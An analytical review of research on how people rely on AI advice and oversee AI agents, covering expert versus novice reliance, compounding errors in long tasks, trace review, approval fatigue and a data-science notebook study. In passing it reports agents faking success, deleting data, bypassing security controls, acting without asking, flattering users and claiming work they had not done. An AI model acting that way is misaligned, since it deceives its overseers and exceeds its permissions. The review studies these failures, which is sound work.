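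Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short patient description and a piece of advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. People had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

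The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, while the other physicians showed no clear preference. But labelling the advice as coming from an AI or a colleague did not detectably affect either group's diagnoses, and wrong advice did about as much harm under either label.

Radiologists were better at seeing that advice was poor. Their ratings fell more than twice as much for wrong advice as the other physicians' ratings did. They were also harder to mislead, but not by much:

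| With the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Wrong diagnosis once | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Right diagnosis both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These figures imply that radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis in about 50 percent of cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 62 percent. Nobody worked without advice, so Gaube and colleagues cannot show how many of these errors the advice caused. The variation within each group was larger than the difference between the groups. No measured characteristic, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled.

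A later experiment did find that an AI label made experts defer more to advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and asked them to revise the score. When the original score was too harsh, the revised scores were 22 percent further from the objective rating if the experts believed that an AI, rather than a person, had given it. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

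The participants were more than 1,300 Greek teachers, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), an account published by one of the researchers' universities. Megalokonomou explains the effect there by saying that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The experiment partly supports this, because teachers saw the AI as more able and more responsible when it was harsh, and these impressions statistically account for over half of the effect. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

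### Tutors who overrule a good aid

The clearest evidence of under-reliance among supposed experts comes from tutoring. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise names what the student did and credits effort, instead of just saying "good job". Everyone first read the same guidelines and examples, then judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of several conditions with labels from GPT-4. The researchers chose responses so that 80 percent of the labels were correct.

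The table shows how often people judged correctly without AI and with the label alone. The column for wrong labels includes unaided judgments of the same kind of case, which show how hard these cases were without AI.

| | Cases the AI got right: unaided / with label | Cases the AI got wrong: unaided / with label | All cases: unaided / with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 74.9% / 79.4% | 48.4% / 34.0% | 69.6% / 70.3% |
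| Lay people | 77.7% / 86.6% | 46.4% / 24.5% | 71.4% / 74.2% |

Consistent with the common claim, the tutors made less use of right labels and were less easily misled by wrong ones. Right labels were four times as common as wrong ones, so the lay people tended to score higher overall with the AI's help. Neither group reached the 80 percent that the AI scored alone.

But the tutors were no better than lay people at the task without AI, so their scepticism did not come from greater skill. They were also young, with an average age of 22. Their training may have made them confident in their own views of good praise, which did not always match those of the two senior tutors and the learning scientist who set the right answers. Chen and colleagues therefore show that people with a professional background can resist good advice, but not that people who are better at the task do so.

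### Experts who answer before they see the advice

Quiz players reject good advice far less often. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI systems as teammates. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with their stated confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The questions were meant to be hard for both people and AI.

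The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6 percent, so the teams and AIs together did better than either alone, which is called complementarity. When a team was wrong and at least one AI had the right answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 3.9 percent of the time. When a team was right and at least one AI was wrong, it switched to a wrong answer 1.7 percent of the time.

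These rates are low partly because in about half of all cases the players had no answer or little confidence in it, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time. Under-reliance was much more common when the players had an answer and some support for it. When one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one, they failed to switch to the right answer in 64.5 percent of cases.

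The players also chose better between conflicting answers when they used their own knowledge of the subject. They were then right about nine times in ten, compared with only about half the time when they relied on the AI systems' stated confidence. Gor and colleagues had no novice group, so they cannot say whether novices would have done worse. Among their nine teams, stronger players were not consistently better at using AI.

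Studies of dermatologists have produced conflicting results. In a web survey published in 2025, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions and relied little on an AI's advice. In the older *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, 12 board-certified dermatologists classified images as melanoma or harmless moles, first alone and then with AI. Their accuracy rose from 65.0 to 73.6 percent. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, which happened in about a tenth of cases, they switched to the wrong answer 39 percent of the time. Answering first therefore does not always keep experts from following wrong advice.

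### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

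In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials where the advice was right as well as those where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the AI had been thoroughly tested as when told that it was still in testing, but the description made no clear difference to civilians.

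Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They take this as evidence that training reduces over-reliance but not algorithm aversion. However, the figures probably include people who already had the right answer. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians. Those counts are close to the estimated totals for all trials with AI advice, which would be about 524 and 1,560 if each participant had five easier rounds and an AI advised in four-ninths of them. If all those trials were counted, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would be recorded as rejecting correct advice. The similar percentages therefore do not show that the groups were equally unwilling to accept a correction.

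The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, though its cause is unclear. During practice, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for these scores. But the cadets took part in 2025, for a small amount of course credit, and the civilians in 2022. Military training, greater familiarity with AI tools and greater motivation could all have contributed. Cadets are also future officers, not specialists in recognising aircraft, so the result is better evidence of what relevant training might do than of what expertise does.

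### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict arises because researchers count errors differently. The tutors misjudged 66.0 percent of cases when the AI's label was wrong, but they had misjudged 51.6 percent of such cases without any label, so the wrong label added only about 14 points. The quiz players' much lower figure of 1.7 percent counts only right answers that a team gave up.

The aid's error rate affects how much expertise appears to matter. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced group scored 2.6 points higher than the least experienced when the suggestion was right and 25.7 points higher when it was wrong. If those gaps held at other error rates, the overall gap would be 9.5 points with an aid that is wrong 30 percent of the time and 3.8 points with one that is wrong 5 percent of the time. A hospital with a good aid might therefore see little difference between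 its senior and junior radiologists until the aid failed. The error rate may also change how people respond to advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people followed wrong advice more often when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore meet wrong advice less often in practice than in an experiment with many errors, but follow it more readily when they do.

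Experts can also check advice more easily in some cases than in others. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice did the most damage on X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers are known to overlook, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A physician who did not think to look there had no reason to doubt the advice. The quiz players, by contrast, could often recognise the right answer when they saw it.

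The studies also define "expert" differently. The less expert group in the chest X-ray experiment were trained physicians, who would have been the experts in a comparison with lay people. Chen's tutors had professional training but no advantage in the task, and Wolczynski's "experts" were people who rated their own financial knowledge highly. Perceived expertise may make people resist advice, while tested skill helps them recognize which advice to resist. If so, professionals who overestimate themselves would lose the most from under-reliance. A researcher could test this by measuring perceived expertise, tested skill and unaided accuracy in the same people.

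The experiments also differed in stakes and feedback. The quiz players competed for points, saw how their AI teammates performed and became better at choosing between them over the tournament. When the AI systems disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27 to 75 percent. Chen's participants typically spent six or seven seconds on a judgment when they saw only a label. Horowitz and Kahn note that, in earlier research, people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. However, none of these experiments put a real patient or aircraft at risk.

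### Experience with AI is a separate variable

Horowitz and Kahn studied knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the task, in 9,000 participants who did the same aircraft task as the cadets. They built an index of AI background from participants' factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

Horowitz and Kahn expected a curved relationship between people's background in AI and their reliance on its advice, and found one. People with the least background were slightly averse to the advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand. On this account, a short introduction to AI could make someone easier to mislead than no introduction would.

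The upper end of the curve is uncertain, because few people in the sample knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions correctly. The survey also took place in 2022, when most AI use did not involve asking a chatbot for advice. In the later comparison with cadets, AI background did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, but the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve.

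The Greek teachers provide some support for the idea that familiarity can increase deference. Monash Business School reports that those who described themselves as confident with technology were among the least likely to correct a harsh score from an AI, as were younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees. Like the participants in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, they may have known enough to expect AI to work well but not enough to expect this kind of error. However, nobody tested what the teachers knew about AI.

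### When a novice outscores an expert

A novice who follows a good aid can do better than an expert who often overrules it. The results of Chen and colleagues make it possible to estimate when. With the label alone, lay people were right in 86.6 percent of cases where the AI was right and 24.5 percent where it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, their expected accuracy is

0.866*q* + 0.245(1 − *q*).

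For the tutors, the corresponding figures are 0.794 and 0.340. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical expert with more skill at the task, who is right in 80 percent of cases when the advice is right and 70 percent when it is wrong. The calculation assumes that people treat advice the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy.

| AI is right in | Lay people | Tutors | More skilled expert |
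|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | 83.5% | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| 80% (as in the experiment) | 74.2% | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| 60% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 76.0% |
| 40% | 49.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% |

The lay people outscore the tutors when the AI is right in more than about 57 percent of cases, but they outscore the more skilled expert only when it is right in more than about 87 percent.

When the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the lay people have the highest average accuracy but do worst on the cases it gets wrong. Of the five errors it makes in 100 cases, they would catch about one, while the skilled expert would catch three or four. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60 percent, perhaps because the cases were unfamiliar, the expert's accuracy would drop by 3.5 points and the lay people's by almost 22. The lay people would also have trouble noticing that the AI had become less accurate. Without the AI, they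 correctly judged 46.4 percent of the cases it got wrong. Seeing its labels reduced that share by nearly half, which left them with fewer correct judgments that might have alerted them to its errors.

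## How errors and approvals add up over many steps

The experiments on expertise mostly tested people on one piece of advice at a time. An AI agent makes many choices in a row, each building on the result of the one before. In the notebook task, the agent invented a label and then treated it as given in every later step.

An early choice also affects what a person thinks to question later. An analyst comparing two models' accuracy has already accepted the label they were trained on. The analyst usually sees a summary instead of the evidence, and checking one sentence of the summary may mean opening the data and rerunning the code.

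### The arithmetic of a long task

Let *e* be the chance that a step introduces an error, and *d* the chance that the person detects and corrects it. A step then leaves an error behind with probability *e*(1 − *d*). If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one error survives *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

With an error rate of 5 percent per step, this gives:

| Steps | No errors detected | Half detected | Nine in ten detected |
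|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 22% |

A reviewer who catches half of all errors still passes a flawed result in 40 percent of 20-step tasks. To limit flawed results to 10 percent of 50-step tasks, the reviewer would have to catch about 96 percent of errors. Halving the agent's error rate per step helps as much as catching half of its errors, but people may then give the agent longer tasks. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), even with an error rate of 1 percent per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps.

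The formula counts every uncorrected error as a failure, although many errors in real work are harmless. It also assumes that a reviewer never replaces a correct step with a wrong one.

### When errors are not independent

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. The formula can be too pessimistic when errors share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads the task in 5 percent of runs, gets all 20 steps wrong in those runs, and makes no other mistakes. Each step still has a 5 percent error rate, but only 5 percent of runs contain an error, compared with 64 percent if the errors were independent.

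Reviewers' misses can also share a cause. Someone who has never heard of label leakage will probably miss it every time. If half the reviewers in a company catch every error and half catch none, the average detection rate is 50 percent, but only the reviewers who catch none pass flawed results, and they do so in 64 percent of 20-step tasks.

Error rates also differ between steps. *LEAD* (2026) studied language models performing long sequences of simple operations and found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. Reviewing only those steps could therefore be more efficient. Suppose 18 steps have an error rate of 1 percent and two have a rate of 41 percent, for an average of 5 percent again. With no review, 71 percent of runs contain an error. A reviewer who checks only the two hard steps and catches 90 percent of the errors in them reduces this to 23 percent. But the reviewer must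 know which steps are hard, and an agent's summary may give those steps no more space than the others.

An error can also make later errors more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes. After a first mistake, agents rarely caught it themselves and often failed to recover, while the run continued to look correct. Some runs that passed their final test had deleted data or faked success along the way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier errors make it more prone to new ones. Based on a manual analysis, it estimates that something similar occurred in about 20 percent of failures on a test of research questions, 33 percent on a test of online shopping and 48 percent on a test of simulated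 household tasks. It cautions that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective.

Measured success rates sometimes fall faster than the formula predicts and sometimes more slowly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed 33.0 percent of tasks about four times as long (0.758 to the fourth power), but it completed 22.2 percent. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their errors. However, the average for all ten models fell from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, a smaller drop than the same calculation predicts (to about 34 percent).

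A number or answer that people see at an earlier step can also pull their later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 312 people. Participants saw an anchor either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. The researchers divided each estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so an estimate equal to the anchor scores 0 and a correct one scores 1. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards. Reading an agent's conclusion before looking at the data puts an analyst in the worse of these two positions, although the experiment tested single estimates and not a chain of them.

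Knowing a result can also influence how people judge the choices that led to it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science in which researchers approve a choice before they can see the estimates that depend on it. The paper did not measure how the researchers behaved when approving choices, so it cannot show how much this order helped.

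A final check can catch several errors at once. If a test of the finished result catches 80 percent of flawed runs, it reduces the 64 percent in the table to about 13 percent. That is better than reviewing all 20 steps and catching half the errors. But the test has to be independent of the work, and the notebook's accuracy figure was not. Even an independent test may show that something is wrong without showing which step caused it.

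### Judging the steps of a fact check

Showing people an AI's intermediate steps might help them find the step that went wrong. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 online participants who judged whether ten claims were true. Each claim consisted of three smaller facts, and participants could read Wikipedia excerpts about each fact. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was right about seven claims and misjudged one or two of the smaller facts in each of the other three.

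The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first saw only the AI's final answer. The second also saw its three steps and its answer to each. The third judged the three facts before seeing the AI's answers, and the fourth did the same and rated how useful each excerpt was. The middle columns below are averages of the published results for each claim.

| | All claims | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | Final agreement with the AI |
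|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw final answer only | 71% | 86% | 34% | 80% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 67% | 86% | 24% | 83% |
| Judged the steps first | 66% | 80% | 34% | 75% |
| Judged the steps and rated excerpts | 62% | 74% | 32% | 72% |

Seeing the steps made people worse at rejecting wrong answers and no better at accepting right ones. Showing the reasoning seems to have made the AI more persuasive, even though the mistake was in that reasoning. People who judged the steps did not get worse at rejecting wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones. Only the group that saw just the final answer exceeded the AI's 70 percent accuracy, and the margin was small.

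He et al. conclude that judging the steps can help when the AI is misleading. Their results for individual claims only partly support this. On one misleading claim, 26 percent of people who judged the steps were right, compared with 9 percent of those who saw only the final answer. On another, those who judged the steps did worse, with 15 percent right compared with 33 percent.

Errors also add up when people judge an answer step by step. Participants judged 73 percent of the smaller facts correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all three facts of a claim right only 39 percent of the time. One true claim included a fact that the excerpts could not settle. The AI was right about it, but only 50 percent of those who judged the steps accepted the claim, compared with 80 percent of those who saw just the final answer. The half of participants who judged the facts more accurately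 also did better on the whole claims (70 percent correct, against 58 percent for the other half), though more careful people would probably do better at both.

Trust did not differ reliably between the groups, although their reliance did. The group that also rated the excerpts reported the highest mental demand. The three facts in each claim were largely independent, so the experiment does not show how a mistake in one step affects the next.

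### Plausible plans

Plans affect the steps that follow. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The agent, built on the older model GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could approve or change each action during execution, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

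| | Trust in the plan matched its quality | Final result correct |
|---|---|---|
| No involvement | 51% | 54% |
| Supervised the execution | 50% | 53% |
| Edited the plan | 50% | 47% |
| Did both | 50% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement reliably improved overall results or made people's trust more accurate. Involvement also raised their mental load and lowered their confidence.

Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87 percent trusted the good ones, and the same percentage trusted the flawed ones. All the plans were orderly and covered most of what the task required. One participant reported leaving most of them unchanged because "they looked fine".

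Some of the flaws were hard to see. In the currency task, the plan put a purchase and a sale into the same step, but the agent could take only one action per step. A reader who knew the task but not this rule would have found nothing missing from the plan. The agent left out one of the transactions, and the task failed for everyone who could not edit the plan. Of those who could, 10 to 13 percent got the right result.

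Participants were sometimes right to trust a flawed plan. The researchers asked them whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but scored their trust against the plan's quality. The flawed plan for a credit card payment produced the right result in 78 percent of fully automatic runs. The trip plan was good, but only 6 percent of its fully automatic runs succeeded, because the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request.

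People who supervised the execution raised the trip's success rate to about 23 percent, so most of them still missed the wrong itinerary. Editing plans had more mixed effects, because people also changed plans that needed no change. When the agent then acted automatically, the alarm task succeeded 75 percent of the time with editing and 95 percent without.

He and colleagues also compared results by plan quality. The agent succeeded with 1.8 percent of the worst plans, 59 percent of the middling ones and 67 percent of the best. The remaining third of tasks with the best plans failed at a later step. People could not change the plan once execution had begun, even if an action revealed what was wrong with it. Today's agents make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but they also write more convincing plans, so the finding that people trusted good and bad plans equally may still apply.

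### Reading an agent's record of its steps

Most agents show a trace, which is a record of their actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to check an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

The first study used an existing interface that lists every step with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three people noticed this, but none reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts that they did not follow up. One saw that the agent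 was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52 percent with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between displays, which may explain part of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can hide a mistake in one of them, much as the AI's visible steps misled the fact-checkers.

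For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this design with the trace alone. Participants judged 77 percent of answers correctly with the new design and 73 percent without it. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both cases, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer right ones. They took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error with the new design and 271 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When they missed an error, their confidence in their judgment averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks beside the requirements contributed to the higher confidence, since the display also ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly reported meeting.

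*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports that its visual display helped people identify key elements of a trace 38 percent faster. This shortens review, but the third study suggests that people can navigate a trace more easily without catching more errors.

Many users do not read the agent's trace closely. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Truong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch the agent work, but most found its trace illegible, and 11 said they switch to other work while they wait. The researchers then built a side panel that lists choices the agent has made without instructions, such as a formula for how much food a party needs. In a study with 16 people, participants spent 13 percent of their waiting time in other browser tabs with the panel and 35 percent without it. The panel also helped them notice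 gaps in their instructions, though it increased their mental workload.

In interviews with 12 users about everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they often did not realise at the time that they had stopped checking, though they could describe these lapses afterwards.

### Failures that users notice, miss and forget

Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from online communities about AI and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds. The posts most often described an agent that kept running without making progress, followed by an agent that ignored an explicit instruction.

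In a survey, 73 experienced users then each rated about five of the 23 kinds of failure for how serious and how noticeable they were. They generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). These included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and reporting work the agent had not done. In one post, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had left one unchanged.

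Users catch a failure more easily when they can see it in the agent's replies. Of the 17 people who read about agents giving in to the user against the evidence, 15 reported having experienced it. Only 5 of 17 reported an agent bypassing a security control, and a survey of users cannot show whether such failures are rare or go unnoticed. The ratings of how easy a failure is to notice also reflect what people expected to notice. Users who reported experiencing a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who did not, perhaps because only people who notice a failure know they have experienced it.

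People who judge an agent by the failures they remember may also underestimate how often it goes wrong. Before reading the descriptions, participants had to recall a failure they had experienced. Only half described a specific one, and together they named 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

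### Approving one action after another

Some agents ask for permission before each action, which in principle lets a person catch every error as it happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approved nearly all individual actions, rejected plans far more often, and caught fewer dangerous actions as sessions grew longer. Anthropic published these findings to justify a product change, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

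A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most individual actions are probably safe. The decline over a session is better evidence of habituation, in which people respond less to a request the more often they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than from greater trust. A company that relies on a long record of approvals to judge whether its staff trust an agent could therefore mistake fatigue for trust.

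With habituation, *d* falls from step to step instead of staying constant. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of errors at the first of 20 steps, and the rate falls evenly to 40 percent by the last. If the agent makes an error at 5 percent of steps, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is about 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for a reviewer who stays at 90. The later steps get the weakest review, although they may be the ones where the agent publishes or deletes something, or makes a payment.

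The higher rejection rate for plans does not measure how many flawed plans people let through. A person can reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, without having found an error in it, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. The higher rate therefore need not conflict with *Plan-Then-Execute*, which found that people trusted good and flawed plans equally.

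Approving actions one at a time also doesn't catch every failure. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within the permissions participants had given them. Each action may be acceptable on its own, and the person may notice only at the end that the agent has rewritten something they wanted to keep.

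## How experts and novices direct an AI agent through a whole task

Approving or rejecting an agent's actions is only a small part of directing it. Someone must also decide what the task is, how to divide it, which assumptions to accept and when the result is good enough. The closest study of how expertise affects these decisions is by Ma and colleagues, who watched 20 professionals attempt the notebook task with the same agent. Anthropic's records of coding sessions cover far more people, but the company knows much less about each of them.

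### Half an hour with a missing label

The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers, all from one large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens. The company had given job applicants several days to do the same task without AI.

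The dataset does not record who left, and the usual mistake is label leakage, in which the model's inputs already contain the answer. If the agent labels employees as having "left" because they work many evenings and attend few meetings, a model trained on the evening and meeting figures can predict the label just by reproducing that rule.

No method can recover the missing data, but an analyst can avoid the circularity and be open about what remains unknown. The graders gave full marks to notebooks in which the analyst described the results as only a prototype and said the company would need real records of departures before trusting them. They also looked for models that left out the columns defining the invented outcome, or that used earlier weeks to predict later ones. Deleting a calculated risk score after turning it into the label was not enough, because the model could rebuild the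 score from the remaining columns.

Ma and colleagues classified people as experts or novices by their own ratings rather than job title, and did not test their skills. A questionnaire covered seven data-science skills and asked about years of experience, confidence, and how often people used each skill with and without AI. The researchers split the scores at the widest gap, which made eight people experts (all five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer) and 12 novices. A quarter of the questions were about using AI for these tasks, so the measure mixes domain expertise with experience of AI tools.

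### Who explored and who pasted

Two researchers classified how each person planned the work and reviewed the result. The counts below are based on their published lists of participants. One novice refused to let the agent build anything and has no classification for review.

| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) | Average completeness of notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning:** pasted the task description | 3 | 6 | 82% |
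| **Planning:** asked the agent questions | 1 | 5 | 38% |
| **Planning:** explored the data and divided up the task | 4 | 1 | 18% |
| **Review:** looked over the surface | 3 | 6 | 79% |
| **Review:** asked the agent questions | 1 | 5 | 46% |
| **Review:** criticised the work and gave directions | 4 | 0 | 16% |

In Ma and colleagues' summary, experts decide and novices approve. One designer, a novice, sent only two prompts in the whole session, first giving the full task description and asking for a plan, then asking whether the result met the list of requirements. By contrast, one expert data scientist chose the simplest approach to keep track of what was going on.

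The summary draws a broader conclusion than the counts support. Similar proportions of experts (three of eight) and novices (five of 12) pasted the task description and reviewed the result superficially. Four experts stood out because they explored the data at the start and then gave critical guidance during review, while the other four did neither.

Novices who wanted to be more involved often didn't know how. One read the agent's answers closely but admitted being unable to spot problems in them. Another spent the session asking sensible questions about the method but had built almost nothing by the end and could not recall the specifics afterwards.

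### Finished notebooks and understood notebooks

The researchers scored the notebooks on completeness (whether they contained the four required parts) and validity (whether the reasoning was sound). They also asked participants five questions about the work, such as how the model defined leaving and which columns it used to make predictions.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Code ran from start to finish and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
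| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Trained models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete than experts', but experts understood their work better on average. Three of the eight experts still scored zero on understanding, so the other five must have averaged about 80 percent, while no novice scored above 60 percent. The experts with little understanding had left nearly everything to the agent. One gave the work to three subagents (agents started by the main agent), did not look at their reasoning, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

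The seven participants with high understanding completed less of their notebooks on average than the other 11 did, 30 percent compared with 76 percent. The expert who kept things simple answered every question correctly but completed an eighth of the notebook. Two designers completed their whole notebooks but scored zero on understanding.

Part of this trade-off may come from the scoring. The researchers left out questions about steps a person had not reached, so someone who built less had fewer questions to get wrong. The time limit also matters, because half an hour of exploration looks like a failure if the session ends there but could save time in a week-long project. Ma and colleagues did not follow the work any further, so they cannot say whether the slower start would have helped later.

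Participants gave practical reasons for wanting to understand the work. One said they would not hand the agent the whole task at once if they had to present the result to management and take responsibility for it. Others pointed out that code is harder to fix when it arrives all at once. An expert also worried about being drawn away from their own first ideas towards whatever the agent had produced.

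### The flaw that survived review

Fifteen of the 20 notebooks contained a trained model, and 11 of those models had label leakage. None of the 11 participants who submitted them noticed, although four were experts. The difference between the groups is tiny, since one more expert with leakage would have put the experts' rate above the novices'. Only two people in the study recognised or explicitly avoided the leakage, and both were expert data scientists. Two novices submitted models without it, but no novice could explain the problem afterwards, so they may have avoided it by luck or because of a choice the agent made.

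Asking the agent to check its own work did not help. One novice had agents criticise one another, and the designer who sent two prompts had the agent compare the notebook with the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but both had the flaw. The graders used a language model to propose scores, which they then checked by hand. In most of the scores they corrected, the model had also overlooked label leakage.

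A second exercise suggests that this kind of error is hard to see even without an agent. Working without AI, the participants had to improve a flawed plan and criticise a flawed notebook on another subject. Seventy percent objected that the analysis left out people who had not adopted the software under study, a mistake that was visible in the text. But nobody noticed that the notebook reported correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. To find that error, they had to compare a sentence with the number behind it, much as finding label leakage requires comparing a high accuracy with the code that defined the label.

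### Trust and stated involvement

Before the session, participants rated their trust in AI for data analysis and their comfort delegating to it. Those who trusted it more were afterwards more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with how they had used AI (0.53), but their notebooks were not detectably more complete or valid. People's confidence in their work would therefore be a better guide to their attitude to AI than to the quality of the work.

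Trust and expertise are hard to separate in this sample because they correlated at about 0.5 and only one of the eight experts had low trust. A novice designer, who had the least trust in the study, still felt forced to let the agent do the work, and ended the session with high mental load and the lowest possible confidence in the result.

Participants also rated their own involvement on the five-level Human Agency Scale, on which a higher level means more human involvement, and the researchers rated the participants' behavior on the same scale. Novices rated themselves about one level too high on average (1.08), with seven of the 12 overstating their involvement and none understating it. Experts were close to accurate on average (−0.12), with three too high and five too low. The designer who used two prompts had chosen "human-led", the fourth level, but the researchers rated the session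 at the second.

The two ratings did not measure quite the same thing, so the gap between them may not reflect poor self-knowledge. On the questionnaire, participants rated the role AI agents can play in their typical work, not how involved they would be in an unfamiliar task. A designer may well lead the agent in design work and follow it in data science. The researchers' ratings were also rough. The two raters chose the same level for only half of the participants, although they never differed by more than one level. The average gap for novices is therefore no larger than a common disagreement between raters.

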